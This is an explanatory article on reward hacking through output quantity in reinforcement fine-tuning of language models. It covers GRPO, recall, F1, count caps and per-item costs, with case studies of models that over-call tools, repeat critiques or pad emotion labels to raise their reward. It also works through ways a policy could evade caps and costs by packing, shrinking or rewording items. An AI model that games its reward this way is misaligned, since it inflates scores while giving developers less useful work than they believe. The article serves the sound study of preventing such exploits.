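# Reward hacking by producing more: count caps, length budgets and per-item costs in the reinforcement fine-tuning of language models

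## What is reinforcement fine-tuning, and how can a reward pay for quantity?

Reinforcement fine-tuning is a late stage in the training of a large language model. The model writes answers to a set of questions, a scoring procedure gives each answer a number called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The reward can go up because the answers get better, but also because they get longer or contain more of whatever the scoring procedure counts. When that happens, training produces a model that writes more without being more useful.

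A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Software picks one, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. Developers first train the model to predict the next token across a very large amount of text, and then usually on example answers (supervised fine-tuning). In both stages, the training data supply the right token at every position. But developers often can't specify what they want token by token. A maths answer is right or wrong as a whole, and a reader who prefers one reply to another rarely knows which word made the difference. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, presents reinforcement learning as the way to train on judgments that come only after the response is complete, and dates its first large-scale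 use on language models to InstructGPT in 2022.

### The training loop

The policy is the model, treated as a rule for choosing the next token given the prompt and everything written so far. A rollout is one complete output sampled from the policy. In most older applications of reinforcement learning, the environment ends an attempt, such as when a game is over or a robot has fallen. In reinforcement fine-tuning, as Yang and colleagues point out, the policy ends the attempt by emitting an end-of-output token, unless it reaches a length limit first. The policy therefore learns how long its answers should be.

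Verma (2026) divides a single pass of training into six stages in *What Broke & Why*, a book-length record of training runs on one or a few graphics processors. The software draws a batch of prompts. The policy writes several rollouts for each prompt while the software records the probability of each token. A reward function scores every finished rollout. The algorithm compares the scores, uses the comparison to compute a loss, and adjusts the model's weights to reduce that loss. The adjusted model then writes the next batch of rollouts.

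Generating the rollouts takes most of the training time because it is the only stage that proceeds one token at a time. Long outputs therefore cost the developer money, but this cost doesn't affect what the policy learns unless the reward includes it.

The reward function can be a rule, such as a check against a known answer. It can also be a reward model, trained on people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which answer people would prefer. Or it can be another language model prompted to grade the output.

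### How GRPO turns scores into updates

A raw score means little by itself. A score of 0.7 might be excellent on a hard question and poor on an easy one, so training algorithms subtract a baseline. The older standard algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), gets its baseline from a second network, typically about as large as the policy, that learns to predict the reward. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which drops the second network. It samples a group of rollouts for the same prompt and uses their average score as the baseline. The advantage of rollout $i$ is

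$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where $r_i$ is its reward, $G$ is the number of rollouts in the group, and std is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread around their average.

Verma works through one maths question with four rollouts, which score 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. The update raises the probability of the tokens in the two right answers and lowers it for those in the two wrong ones. GRPO limits how far one step can move these probabilities, typically to within about 20 percent of their earlier values, and a further penalty usually keeps the policy near the model it started from.

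In the basic version of GRPO, every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, regardless of which sentences raised the score. If a correct answer contains two paragraphs of padding, the update makes the padding more likely along with the reasoning. Over many groups, these effects should mostly cancel out, since padding also appears in wrong answers, where the update makes it less likely. They no longer cancel out when the padding itself raises the score.

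The model learns nothing from a group in which every rollout scores the same, because every advantage is zero. Verma's first serious run stayed at a reward of exactly 0.000 for 156 steps because the task was far too hard and every rollout failed. Switching to an easier task fixed the problem. Another remedy is a graded reward, which gives partial credit so that two wrong answers can score differently. This is a good reason to reward each item: a rollout that finds three of five bugs then scores above one that finds none, and the model can learn from the difference. But Verma also points out that a graded reward can be gamed in more ways.

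### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means raising the measured reward in a way that its designers did not intend and would not want. The measured reward is a proxy for a true objective that nobody can compute directly. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) write $r^\star$ for the true objective and $\tilde r$ for the proxy, and describe hacking as training that shifts probability towards outputs that score high on $\tilde r$ while doing worse on $r^\star$. They tie this to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Early in training the two quantities tend to rise together, which is why the proxy looked reasonable. Stronger optimisation then pushes the policy towards kinds of output that were rare in the evaluator's training data, where the score depends increasingly on surface features.

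Definitions of reward hacking differ on whether the true reward has to fall. *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation* (Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2022) reports a common usage that also covers cases in which the proxy reward rises while the true reward stays the same. This looser definition is probably more useful for outputs that grow. An answer with four redundant sentences at the end may be no less correct than the same answer without them, yet it earns a higher reward. A related term, specification gaming, covers any way of meeting an objective as literally stated while missing its purpose. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reserves "reward hacking" for exploits aimed at the reward or the measurement.

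*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (OpenAI, 2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes the classic case, an agent that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. People play to finish the race, preferably ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route. The researchers had assumed that a high score would go with good racing. Instead, the agent circled in an isolated lagoon, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet on average it scored 20 percent higher than human players.

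Circling kept adding to the score because the targets reappeared. If each target had counted only once, circling would have added nothing after the first lap. A reward that gives points for each sentence has the same problem, because a language model can always write another sentence.

### Three ways for a reward to rise with quantity

A reward can rise with quantity because it counts or sums items, scores recall, or comes from a learned judge that gives longer outputs higher scores. An item here is any unit of output that a reward can count, such as a claim, a label, a critique, a tool call or a step of reasoning.

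The most direct way to reward quantity is to count items. Suppose a model proofreads letters and earns a point for every error it flags. Four rollouts on the same letter flag 3, 5, 5 and 7 errors. The mean is 5 and the standard deviation is about 1.4, so the advantages are roughly −1.4, 0, 0 and +1.4. The update pushes the policy towards whatever the seven-flag rollout did, even if the letter did not contain seven errors. Once the policy averages seven flags, a rollout needs eight or nine to earn a positive advantage.

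Dividing by the standard deviation makes advantages independent of the scale of the rewards, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes, so reducing the bonus to a hundredth of a point per flag would leave the four advantages in this example unchanged. A smaller bonus has less influence only when a larger part of the reward, such as the correctness of a final answer, also varies within the group.

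Some reward models score each step of a solution instead of the solution as a whole, and training then maximises the expected sum of the step scores (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*). If all the scores are positive, a twelve-step solution adds up twice as many of them as a six-step solution. The step-scored variant of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* reduces this effect by first subtracting the group's average step score, so that only better-than-average steps add to the total, but splitting one good step into two good steps would still raise the total.

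Recall is the share of the wanted items that the output contains. Suppose a model lists the allergens in recipes for a café menu, and its reward is recall. For a recipe with four allergens, a rollout that names three of them and nothing else has a recall of 0.75. Another rollout copies out a stock list of fourteen common allergens, which happens to include all four, so its recall is 1.0. The stock list gets the higher reward, even though it doesn't tell a customer with a nut allergy whether the dish contains nuts.

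Precision, the share of the produced items that were wanted, picks up the difference. It is 1.0 for the careful rollout and 4/14, or about 0.29, for the stock list. F1 combines the two numbers as their harmonic mean, a kind of average that stays close to the lower one:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The careful rollout has an F1 of about 0.86 and the stock list about 0.44, so a reward based on F1 would instead rank the careful rollout higher.

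A learned judge can reward quantity even if nobody programs it to count anything. Pang and colleagues imagine developers who want a model to negotiate well and pay annotators to label paragraphs as effective or not. The annotators carelessly mark every long paragraph as effective. A reward model trained on those labels gives high scores to long text even when it is nonsense, and the policy learns to produce long nonsense. The tendency of a reward model or judge to score longer outputs higher, regardless of quality, is called length bias. It can arise even when annotators are far more careful than those in the example. Wang and colleagues list verbosity among the surface features that remain when developers reduce a complicated preference to a single number, and they add that such features are easier to produce than better reasoning.

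### What "unbounded" means

Even when a model's reward rises with quantity, every rollout stops, either at the end-of-sequence token or at a length limit. The limit is part of the formal set-up; Pan and colleagues define the horizon of the training problem as the maximum response length. In the *DeepSeekMath* runs, that maximum was 1,024 tokens. The reward can also be bounded, as with recall, which can never exceed 1. It is therefore more useful to call output unbounded when the reward gives the policy no incentive to stop before the limit.

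By default, the reward gives a model no reason to finish sooner. Reinforcement learning can penalize delay with a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the reward once for every step before it arrives. According to Yang and colleagues, nearly all training systems for language models set this factor to 1, so a correct answer receives the same reward after 2,000 tokens as after 200. With a factor of 0.999 per token, the longer answer would keep about 14 percent of its reward and the shorter one about 82 percent. Yang and colleagues regard discounting as a largely unexplored way to control length.

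A reward that doesn't penalize length is fairly harmless as long as extra tokens don't increase it. If they increase it even slightly, the policy has a reason to keep writing and no penalty for doing so, so outputs will probably grow towards the length limit. This growth alone doesn't prove hacking, because extra tokens also give a model room to work through a hard problem and correct its mistakes. Some of the growth in length during training happens for this reason.

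### Caps, budgets and costs

A count cap is a limit on how many items the model may produce, or on how many of them can count toward the reward. In *GRAD* (2025), a model writes worked examples for a second model to read before answering a question. Part of the reward depends on the number of examples and reaches its maximum at four. The stated purpose of the cap is to keep the model from collecting reward with excessive or low-quality examples.

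A length budget is a limit or target for the number of tokens in an output, which developers enforce by cutting the output off or by lowering its reward. *ARCHER* (2026), on training small models to reason and use tools, has a gentle version of the penalty:

$$P_{\rm len} = \lambda \max\left(0, \frac{T - T_{\max}}{T_{\max}}\right)$$

Here $T$ is the length of the rollout, $T_{\max}$ is the allowed length and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. A rollout within the allowed length loses no reward, and one that is 50% longer than allowed loses $\lambda/2$. Harsher schemes give no reward to an output that exceeds the allowed length.

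A per-item or per-token cost subtracts a fixed amount from the reward for each item or token, starting with the first. If an answer has quality score $q$ and the cost per token is $c$, a rollout of $T$ tokens receives a reward of $q - cT$. A 300-token answer therefore loses $300c$, whereas the penalty in *ARCHER* would subtract nothing until the answer passed $T_{\max}$.

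## When does one more item raise the reward?

A model that has listed five items can add a sixth or stop. If a sixth item raises the reward on average, six-item rollouts will tend to score higher than five-item ones, and training will lengthen the list. The list should stop growing when one more item no longer raises the average reward. That point depends on how the reward combines right and wrong items, and simple algebra is enough to find it.

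Suppose the model has written $n$ items, of which $h$ are right on average, and the next item would be right with probability $p$. For rewards that involve recall, let $W$ be the number of wanted items.

### Rewards with no stopping point

The simplest reward gives one point for each right item and nothing for a wrong one. The next item then adds $p$ to the expected reward, which is a gain unless the item is certain to be wrong. Recall is the same sum divided by $W$, so the next item adds $p/W$. In *One Policy Is Enough* (2026), a model that answers chemistry questions with software tools learned from a recall reward to make about 18 tool calls per question, when about 3 would have been enough.

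Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, trained models on this kind of sum without running into the problem. Their prompt asks for a fixed number of answers, such as three possible diagnoses for a patient, and a separate part of the reward requires the answers to be distinct. Without the fixed number, the sum would reward every extra diagnosis.

They also trained a version that outputs a confidence for each answer. The penalty is the squared gap between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), averaged over the answers. This penalty wouldn't stop a list from growing either. A model could add an answer with a 5 percent chance of being right and give it a confidence of 0.05. The expected penalty on that answer is 0.05 × 0.95, slightly less than the 0.05 it adds in expected hits, and averaging reduces the penalty further.

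When a question has only one right answer, the sum over distinct answers becomes a reward for getting at least one hit. For $n$ independent guesses that are each right with probability $p$, the chance of a hit is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If each guess is independently correct with probability $p = 0.1$, the chance that at least one is correct is 0.65 with 10 guesses and 0.88 with 20. An extra guess helps only if all the earlier ones missed, so the gains shrink. The 11th guess adds about 0.035 and the 21st about 0.012. The gains never reach zero, but those from very late guesses are probably too small to stand out from the random differences between rollouts, so a model trained this way may drift towards long lists slowly.

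### Rewards with a stopping point

Precision is $h/n$, and adding an item changes it to $(h+p)/(n+1)$. The new value is higher only if

$$p > \frac{h}{n}$$

In other words, an extra item has to be likelier to be right than the average item already there. If the model lists its best candidates first, every later item falls below that average, so a reward based on precision alone favours a single item. (Precision is undefined for an empty output, so the developer has to decide what silence scores.)

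A developer can end up with something close to precision by a less obvious route. Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AffectGPT-RL*, trained a model to name the emotions of a person in a video, using any words it liked. Their scoring method ignored synonyms, so redundant words cost nothing, while each additional word might match one in the reference answer. The model learned to write long strings of emotion words. One of their remedies multiplies the reward by the number of reference words divided by the number of words the model wrote, whenever the model wrote more. If the reward were plain recall, the product would be

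$$\frac{h}{W}\times\frac{W}{n}=\frac{h}{n}$$

which is precision. Their score is more complicated than recall, so the match is only approximate, but the penalty did end the overlong outputs, and the model's test score slipped only from 68.39 to 67.79.

With $W$ held fixed, F1 works out to $2h/(n+W)$. The same algebra shows that an extra item raises it only if

$$p > \frac{h}{n+W} = \frac{F_1}{2}$$

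Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) proved in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* that, if a classifier's probabilities are accurate, the output with the highest F1 includes an item only if the item's probability is at least half of that F1. Since F1 can't exceed 1, the threshold can't exceed 0.5, so an item that is more likely to be right than wrong always belongs in the output.

The probability threshold for including an item also depends on the other candidates. In an example from Lipton and colleagues, an item with a probability of 0.1 belongs in the output if it is the best one available. If the same item is among many candidates with probabilities of 0.5, the best F1 is close to 2/3, so the threshold rises to about 1/3 and the item should be left out.

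$F_\beta$, a weighted version of F1, counts recall more heavily when $\beta$ is above 1. The same derivation gives a threshold of $F_\beta/(1+\beta^2)$ for adding an item, which is about 39 percent of the score for $\beta = 1.25$ and 20 percent for $\beta = 2$. A larger $\beta$ should therefore let in weaker items. In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a model on medical questions with $\beta$ set to 1, 1.25 and 2. Their recall measures how much of a checklist the answer covers, and their precision is the share of sentences that are both necessary and correct, so the formula applies only loosely. Precision fell as expected, from 53.2 percent to 49.0 and then 43.6. Recall rose from 32.5 percent to 35.8 and then stayed about level at 35.5, so raising $\beta$ to 2 let in weaker sentences without covering more of the checklist.

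With a per-item cost, the reward is the number of hits minus $c$ for every item. If the next item has probability $p$ of being a hit, it changes the expected reward by $p - c$, so it raises the expected reward only if $p > c$. If the reward subtracts $c$ only for wrong items, the next item raises the expected reward when $p > c/(1+c)$, so with a penalty of one point per error, the item must be more likely right than wrong.

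*Playing with Words, Improving with Rewards* (2026) uses a reward of this second kind for a game in which a model guesses which words on a board a clue refers to. The reward adds the fraction of target words found and subtracts the fraction of other words picked by mistake. If the two fractions have equal weight, a guess raises the expected reward when its chance of being right exceeds the targets' share of the board. With 4 targets and 12 other words, this threshold is 0.25, the same as the chance that a random pick is right.

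### A worked example

The following example is constructed for illustration, and its numbers come from no experiment. A model answers questions by listing facts. Its best candidate is right with probability 0.9, and each further candidate is 0.8 times as likely to be right as the one before, so the $i$-th has probability

$$p_i = 0.9\times 0.8^{\,i-1}$$

The first eight probabilities are 0.90, 0.72, 0.58, 0.46, 0.37, 0.29, 0.24 and 0.19. The expected number of correct facts stays below 4.5, however long the list is. The model writes the candidates most likely to be right first. *Optimizing F-measure* (2012) proved that ranking candidates by probability and cutting the list at the right place is optimal for F1 and its weighted versions. For the other rewards, replacing a likely item with an unlikely one can't help.

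| Reward | Another item pays if | Items written | Right on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of hits | $p > 0$ | no end | approaches 4.5 |
| Sum of hits, at most 20 items | $p > 0$, up to the cap | 20 | 4.4 |
| Sum of hits minus 0.2 per item | $p > 0.2$ | 7 | 3.6 |
| F1, with 5 wanted facts | $p > F_1/2$ | 5 | 3.0 |
| Precision | $p >$ current precision | 1 | 0.9 |
| Sum of hits minus more than 0.9 per item | never | 0 | 0 |

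Under the plain sum, the 21st fact still raises the expected reward, although it has only about a 1 percent chance of being right. A cap of 20 excludes that fact, but the capped list still contains nearly 16 wrong facts, most of them near the end. With a cost of 0.2 per fact, the model writes only seven facts. The thirteen extra facts written under the cap add about 0.9 right facts and 12.1 wrong ones.

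Subtracting the same amount per item can have very different effects on different rewards. Suppose the developer subtracts 0.2 per item from a reward for getting at least one hit. The first fact misses only 10 percent of the time, so the second adds 0.72 × 0.1, or about 0.07, to the chance of a hit. This is less than the 0.2 subtracted, so the model now stops after one fact instead of seven.

### Filling, packing, shrinking and silence

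The example also predicts how a model could keep its reward high while getting around each bound.

If the reward is still rising when the list reaches the cap, the model will fill the cap. In this example the reward is still rising at the 20th fact, so the model writes all 20, and it would write 30 if the developer raised the cap to 30. The cap limits the number of wrong facts but doesn't reduce the incentive to pad. If many outputs have exactly the maximum number of facts, on easy and hard questions alike, the cap is probably the only thing stopping them from getting longer. Adding a cost of 0.2 per fact would make the cap of 20 irrelevant here, because the model would stop at 7.

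A model can reduce the effect of a per-item cost by packing several facts into one item. Suppose the scorer gives a point for each right fact but deducts 0.2 for each numbered item, and the model learns to put two facts in each. Adding a pair then raises the expected reward if the two facts' probabilities of being right add up to more than 0.2. The probabilities for the ninth and tenth facts add up to 0.27, so the model includes them, but those for the eleventh and twelfth add up to 0.17, so it leaves them out. It writes 10 facts in 5 items, and its expected reward rises from about 2.2 to 3.0. With three facts per item, it would write 12 facts in 4 items. If nothing limits the size of an item, the model can put everything into one and keep adding facts after a single deduction of 0.2. Packing also weakens a cap on the number of items, since 20 items with two facts each contain 40 facts.

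There is some evidence that the choice of unit matters in real training. Ryu and colleagues measured precision per sentence in one run and per line in another, where a line could hold several sentences. Answers were about a third longer in the run that counted lines. Packing more sentences onto each line would produce this result, but they don't report whether the model did so.

A per-token cost removes the benefit of packing, but it rewards the model for shortening each fact. Suppose the cost is 0.2 per 15 tokens. A 15-token fact costs 0.2, as before, and the model writes 7 of them. If the model can shorten each fact to 5 tokens, the cost per fact falls to 0.067, and adding a fact raises the expected reward whenever its probability of being correct is above that figure. The twelfth fact has a probability of 0.077 and the thirteenth 0.062, so the model writes 12 facts. Total output drops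 from 105 tokens to 60, which would look like an improvement if only length were tracked, but the expected number of wrong facts rises from about 3.4 to 7.8.

A length budget has the same weakness. With a budget of 75 tokens, the model can write 5 facts of 15 tokens each, about 3.0 of them right, or 15 facts of 5 tokens each, about 4.3 of them right. Under the plain sum, the second list gets a higher reward, even though more than ten of its facts are wrong. Shortening a fact helps the reader if the model cuts filler such as "it is worth noting that", but not if it cuts the date that makes the fact checkable. The reward in the example doesn't account for this difference.

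If the per-item cost exceeds the value of even the best item, the model maximizes its reward by producing nothing. In the example this takes a cost above 0.9, but the threshold may be much lower early in training, when the model is less accurate. If its best candidate is right only 15 percent of the time, a cost of 0.2 makes an empty answer the best one available. Once every rollout is empty, every advantage is zero, and the model never becomes accurate enough for an item to be worth its cost. *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a related failure, in which three of the 50 reward functions tested ruined the model because strong penalties, applied whether or not the answer was correct, dominated training before the model had found any good behaviour.

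### A cap fixes the quantity and a cost fixes the price

In the example, a cap of 7 and a cost of 0.2 produce the same seven facts, but their results differ when the questions vary. Suppose the best candidate on a harder question has a probability of 0.5 and the rest decline at the same rate as before. With a cost of 0.2 the model writes 5 facts, while with a cap of 7 it writes 7, the last of which has a 13 percent chance of being right. On an easier question, where the probabilities start at 0.9 and decline by only 5 percent each time, the model writes 30 facts with the cost. With the cap it still stops at 7, although the eighth fact has a 63 percent chance of being right.

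Economists have studied the same choice in the regulation of pollution, where a government can limit emissions or charge for them. Martin Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) shows that the two are equivalent if the regulator knows all the costs and benefits, but not under uncertainty. His *Prices or Quantities Dominate Banking and Borrowing* (2018) explains that a fixed price stabilises the cost of the last unit and lets the quantity vary, while a fixed quantity does the reverse. For lists, a per-item cost holds the last fact to the same standard on every question, while a cap sets the same maximum number of facts for every question, however good or bad the last one is.

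In Weitzman's analysis, a charge on pollution works better than a limit when the harm from each extra unit rises slowly compared with the polluter's cost of cutting back, and a limit works better when the harm rises steeply. By analogy, a per-item cost suits a list where every extra fact takes the reader about the same time to check, and a cap suits a form with five boxes, where a sixth answer is useless. Combining the two can do at least as well as either alone, because each is a special case of the combination.

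The developer still has to choose the per-item cost, which should equal the burden an extra item puts on the reader, as a fraction of the value of a correct item. If a reader would put up with checking five facts to get one correct fact, the cost should be 0.2, but developers rarely know this number. Weitzman argues that it is generally no easier to name the right price than the right quantity, since both require the same information. An error in the cost also changes the output on every question, whereas a cap that is somewhat too high does no harm on questions where the model would have stopped before reaching it. A correctly set cost removes the incentive to pad, which a cap does not, but it is harder to set.

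The analogy is limited because a factory owner can work out the best response to a charge, whereas a language model changes through many small updates based on sampled rollouts. Training may therefore never produce the packing or shrinking that the arithmetic predicts.

### What the calculations assume

The calculations treat the items as independent, the probabilities as known, and the scorer as impossible to fool.

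Independence matters most for the reward that needs at least one hit. Ten rewordings of the same guess are all right or all wrong, so if the guess has a 10 percent chance of being right, the chance of at least one hit is still 10 percent, while the formula gives 65 percent. The calculations for the plain sum and the per-item cost need only the average chance that each item earns a point, so they are less sensitive to this assumption. The F1 calculation also simplifies by fixing the number of wanted facts at five, though with independent candidates that number would vary from question to question.

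If the model can't tell good candidates from bad ones, the stopping rules lead it to list either all of them or none. Suppose that 5 of 100 candidates are wanted, so that each has a probability of 0.05 as far as the model can tell. With a per-item cost of 0.2, it does best to list nothing, and with a cost of 0.04, it does best to list all 100. F1 also favours listing all 100, for a score of about 0.10. Lipton and colleagues proved that listing everything maximises F1 for any classifier that has no information, however rare the wanted items are. Their example is a system that tags biomedical articles using a vocabulary of 26,853 labels. If it loses the features that identify rare labels, it maximises F1 averaged over labels by applying those rare labels often.

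A scorer that accepts some wrong facts does more damage than either of these, because it can remove the stopping point. Suppose it accepts a quarter of them. A fact with probability $p$ of being correct then earns a point with probability $p + 0.25(1-p)$, which is never below 0.25. With a per-item cost of 0.2, every additional fact therefore raises the expected reward. A per-item cost limits the list only if it is higher than the rate at which the scorer accepts wrong facts.

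A model can similarly exploit F1 by repeating itself if the scorer gives credit for copies. Suppose it repeats its best fact, which has a 90 percent chance of being right. After $n$ copies, the next one raises expected F1 if its chance of being right exceeds $0.9n/(n+W)$, where $W$ is the number of items in the reference answer. This threshold is always below 0.9, so every additional copy raises expected F1.

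Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, trained models to compare two answers and write critiques of them. They rewarded critiques that matched those of human reviewers, and had chosen F1 over recall because recall had led to too many critiques. With longer training, the models began to repeat identical critiques. The reward for the critiques rose, the reward for choosing the better answer fell, and the responses became excessively long. To fix this, the researchers told the language model that did the scoring to check for repeated arguments first.

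## What happens when a reward counts hits and ignores misses?

Adding an item to a list can raise a recall reward but cannot lower it, so the list should grow until something other than the reward stops it. The chemistry experiment in *One Policy Is Enough* closely matches this prediction.

The model in that experiment might look up a compound's identification number in a database, then use the number to fetch the compound's molecular weight. Each question comes with a reference chain of two to six calls, 3.15 on average. On each turn the model writes brief reasoning and one call, then reads the result. It continues until it gives a final answer or has used 16 turns.

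The researchers trained Qwen-2.5-7B for 100 steps of GRPO with five rollouts per question. They skipped the usual warm-up on example chains so that it would not dampen the effects of any fault in the reward. The reward was the share of reference calls that the model made with the right tool and arguments. Calls outside the reference chain did not lower the reward.

Before training, the model had a recall of 86.17 percent and a precision of 85.09 percent. Training on the recall reward raised recall to 98.25 percent but cut precision to 19.70 percent. After training, the model made an average of 18.33 calls per question, and 49.6 percent of them repeated a tool it had already used. In 97.0 percent of runs, it used up its calls without giving an answer.

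The repair was to replace recall with F1. The researchers tried three versions, and each brought the number of calls back to about three:

| Reward | Calls per question | Calls repeating a tool | Runs without an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall of calls, with arguments | 18.33 | 49.6% | 97.0% |
| F1 over the set of tool names | 3.13 | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| F1 over the list of calls, with arguments | 3.06 | 1.1% | 0.0% |
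| Tool F1 plus a score for reporting the returned values | 3.16 | 3.9% | 0.0% |

The researchers adopted F1 over the list of calls as the reward, which gave a precision of 94.33 percent and a recall of 89.98 percent. Recall was about 8 points lower than when the model called everything, but still about 4 points higher than before training. The same reward also corrected over-calling in Llama-3.1-8B, which had over-called from the start. Training raised its precision from 36.70 to 95.31 percent and its recall from 84.90 to 93.64 percent.

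### Counting calls as a list or as a set

Suppose a question needs three calls, and the model makes all three and then repeats one of them three more times. Counted as a set, the output still contains three distinct calls, so precision and F1 are both 1. Counted as a list, it contains six calls, of which only three match, so precision drops to 0.5 and F1 to 0.67. Only list counting penalizes duplicates, and it penalizes each one as much as any other wrong call.

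A set of tool names can also hide missing calls. If a question asks for the molecular weights of two compounds, the chain needs two calls to the weight tool, but a single call completes the set.

In the experiment, however, the set-based reward produced the fewest repeats. A duplicate neither raises nor lowers set F1, so training doesn't encourage it. The recall reward probably encouraged repeats because many of them weren't true duplicates. The 49.6 percent figure includes any second use of a tool, and calling the same tool with new arguments is another chance to match the reference. List counting was a sensible precaution, but this experiment doesn't show that it was needed.

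### What the 16-turn limit did

The turn limit kept the rollouts finite and limited the cost of training, but it didn't make the model choose its calls more carefully or answer before its turns ran out. The reward depended only on the calls, so a run that completed the reference chain and then ran out of turns scored as high as one that went on to answer the question.

The reported mean of 18.33 calls is higher than the limit of 16. *One Policy Is Enough* doesn't explain the difference, but some turns may have contained more than one call. The precision and recall figures imply about 15.7 scored calls per question, which fits the limit better. Either way, the model seems to have kept making calls until it reached the limit.

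*ReZero* (2025) trains a model to keep searching when a search fails, and rewards retrying only if the output ends with a complete answer. The same condition would have helped with the missing answers in the chemistry experiment, because 97 percent of runs would have received no reward. But the model could still have made calls until the last turn and answered there, so the precision term would still have been needed. *ReZero* also penalises queries that duplicate or closely resemble earlier ones.

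### Critiques: recall fails, then F1 fails

Wang and colleagues tried both rewards in turn in their critique experiment. Rewarding a model only for choosing the better of two answers gives a weak signal, since a model that guesses is right half the time. In the leading models they tested, 20 to 30 percent of correct choices came with a flawed critique. They therefore also rewarded the model for matching a human reviewer's arguments, using another language model, GPT-5-mini, to extract the arguments and count the matches.

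They first compared several scoring methods on 49 critiques that they had labelled by hand as sound or unsound. When Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the critiques and counted every argument, recall matched the hand labels in 46 cases, F1 in 42 and precision in 39. Recall was the most accurate measure, but it failed as a reward. As the model produced more and more critiques, its training reward rose while its benchmark results got worse.

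Both results can be true because the 49 critiques came from models that had not been trained against this score. Few of those critiques would have contained arguments added just to raise recall. A scorer's accuracy on ordinary outputs is therefore poor evidence of how well it will work as a training reward.

F1 lasted longer, although the way Wang and colleagues used it weakened its penalty for extra arguments. The model received 1 point for a correct choice and a fixed bonus if the F1 of its critique was above 0.5. Suppose the human reviewer made $W$ arguments and the model's critique contains all of them among $n$ arguments in total. Then

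$$F_1 = \frac{2W}{n+W} > 0.5 \quad\text{whenever}\quad n < 3W$$

With four reference arguments, a critique with eleven arguments earns the same bonus as one with four. A twelfth argument would lose the bonus, but the seven extra arguments before it carry no penalty. If the reward were F1 itself, each of those seven would have lowered the score.

In longer training, the model exploited F1 by repeating identical critiques. Under the revised instructions, the scorer first checks for repetition. If any point appears more than once, it sets precision, recall and F1 to zero. Otherwise, it counts the distinct arguments and lets each one match only once. This is much harsher than list counting, where a duplicate only lowers precision. It also relies on a language model to detect repetition, and a policy might learn to reword a point until the scorer misses it.

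Wang and colleagues don't report any such rewording, and their final models trained for 1,200 steps, up from 150 in the early experiments. The final model's critiques contained 4,436 different adjectives and verbs, compared with 1,633 for a model rewarded only for its choices, which suggests that it wasn't just repeating a few stock phrases. But they don't report how many critiques showed each exploit, so it's hard to judge how severe the problem was or whether the new instructions removed it completely.

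Part of the stability may come from another rule, which gives the critique bonus only when the model chooses the right answer. Without that rule, the average benchmark score fell from 64.81 to 62.82 percent, and the reward stagnated or declined late in training.

### Emotion words: an F1 that synonyms can get around

The emotion-labelling experiment by Lian and colleagues also used a kind of F1, but the model still learned to write long strings of words because of what counts as an item in the score.

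Their scorer first reduces each word to its base form, so that "happier" becomes "happy". It then merges synonyms, so that "joyful" also becomes "happy". Next, it replaces each specific emotion with a core emotion using an emotion wheel, a chart that arranges specific emotions around a few core ones. It removes duplicates and computes F1 over the remaining groups. It does this with five different wheels and averages the results.

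If the reference answer is "happy" and the model writes "happy, joyful, cheerful", all three words may fall in one group, giving a precision of 1. The two extra words then go unpenalized, as duplicate calls do under set counting. Unlike an exact duplicate, a near-synonym can also raise the score, because the five wheels group words differently and a word that is redundant on one wheel may match another reference word on a different wheel. A word in a wrong group lowers precision, but the model can often avoid this by adding only words close in meaning to those it has already written.

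The researchers started from a model trained on about 31,000 labelled videos and applied GRPO to another 1,000. Besides multiplying the reward by the ratio of reference words to predicted words, they tried a reciprocal penalty and a ratio of logarithms. With $n$ predicted words and $W$ true labels, the three compare as follows:

| Case | $\frac{1}{n-W+1}$ | $\frac{W}{n}$ | $\frac{\log W}{\log n}$ |
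|---|---|---|---|
| 3 true labels, 9 predicted | 0.14 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 3 true labels, 4 predicted | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| 2 true labels, 3 predicted | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| 1 true label, 2 predicted | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

All three penalties ended the overlong answers. On a test of 532 videos, the model scored 67.60 with the reciprocal penalty, 67.79 with the ratio and 68.05 with the logarithms, compared with 68.39 with no penalty. *AffectGPT-R1* (Lian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an earlier version of the same work, reports a score of 62.52 without reinforcement learning, so the penalties removed less than one point of a gain of nearly six.

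Even that small loss may not reflect lower accuracy. The test uses the same synonym-blind score as the training, so some of the 68.39 may come from the extra words themselves. The penalties differ by too little to rank. Three repeated runs gave averages of 67.74, 68.05 and 68.00, with a standard deviation of 0.33 for the ratio.

Lian and colleagues report that the reciprocal penalty degraded the reward during training, and they prefer the other two. It may have done so because, as the table shows, it halves the reward for a single extra word, even when the reference contains many labels. A model that adds one doubtful word loses half its reward whether it found five correct emotions or one.

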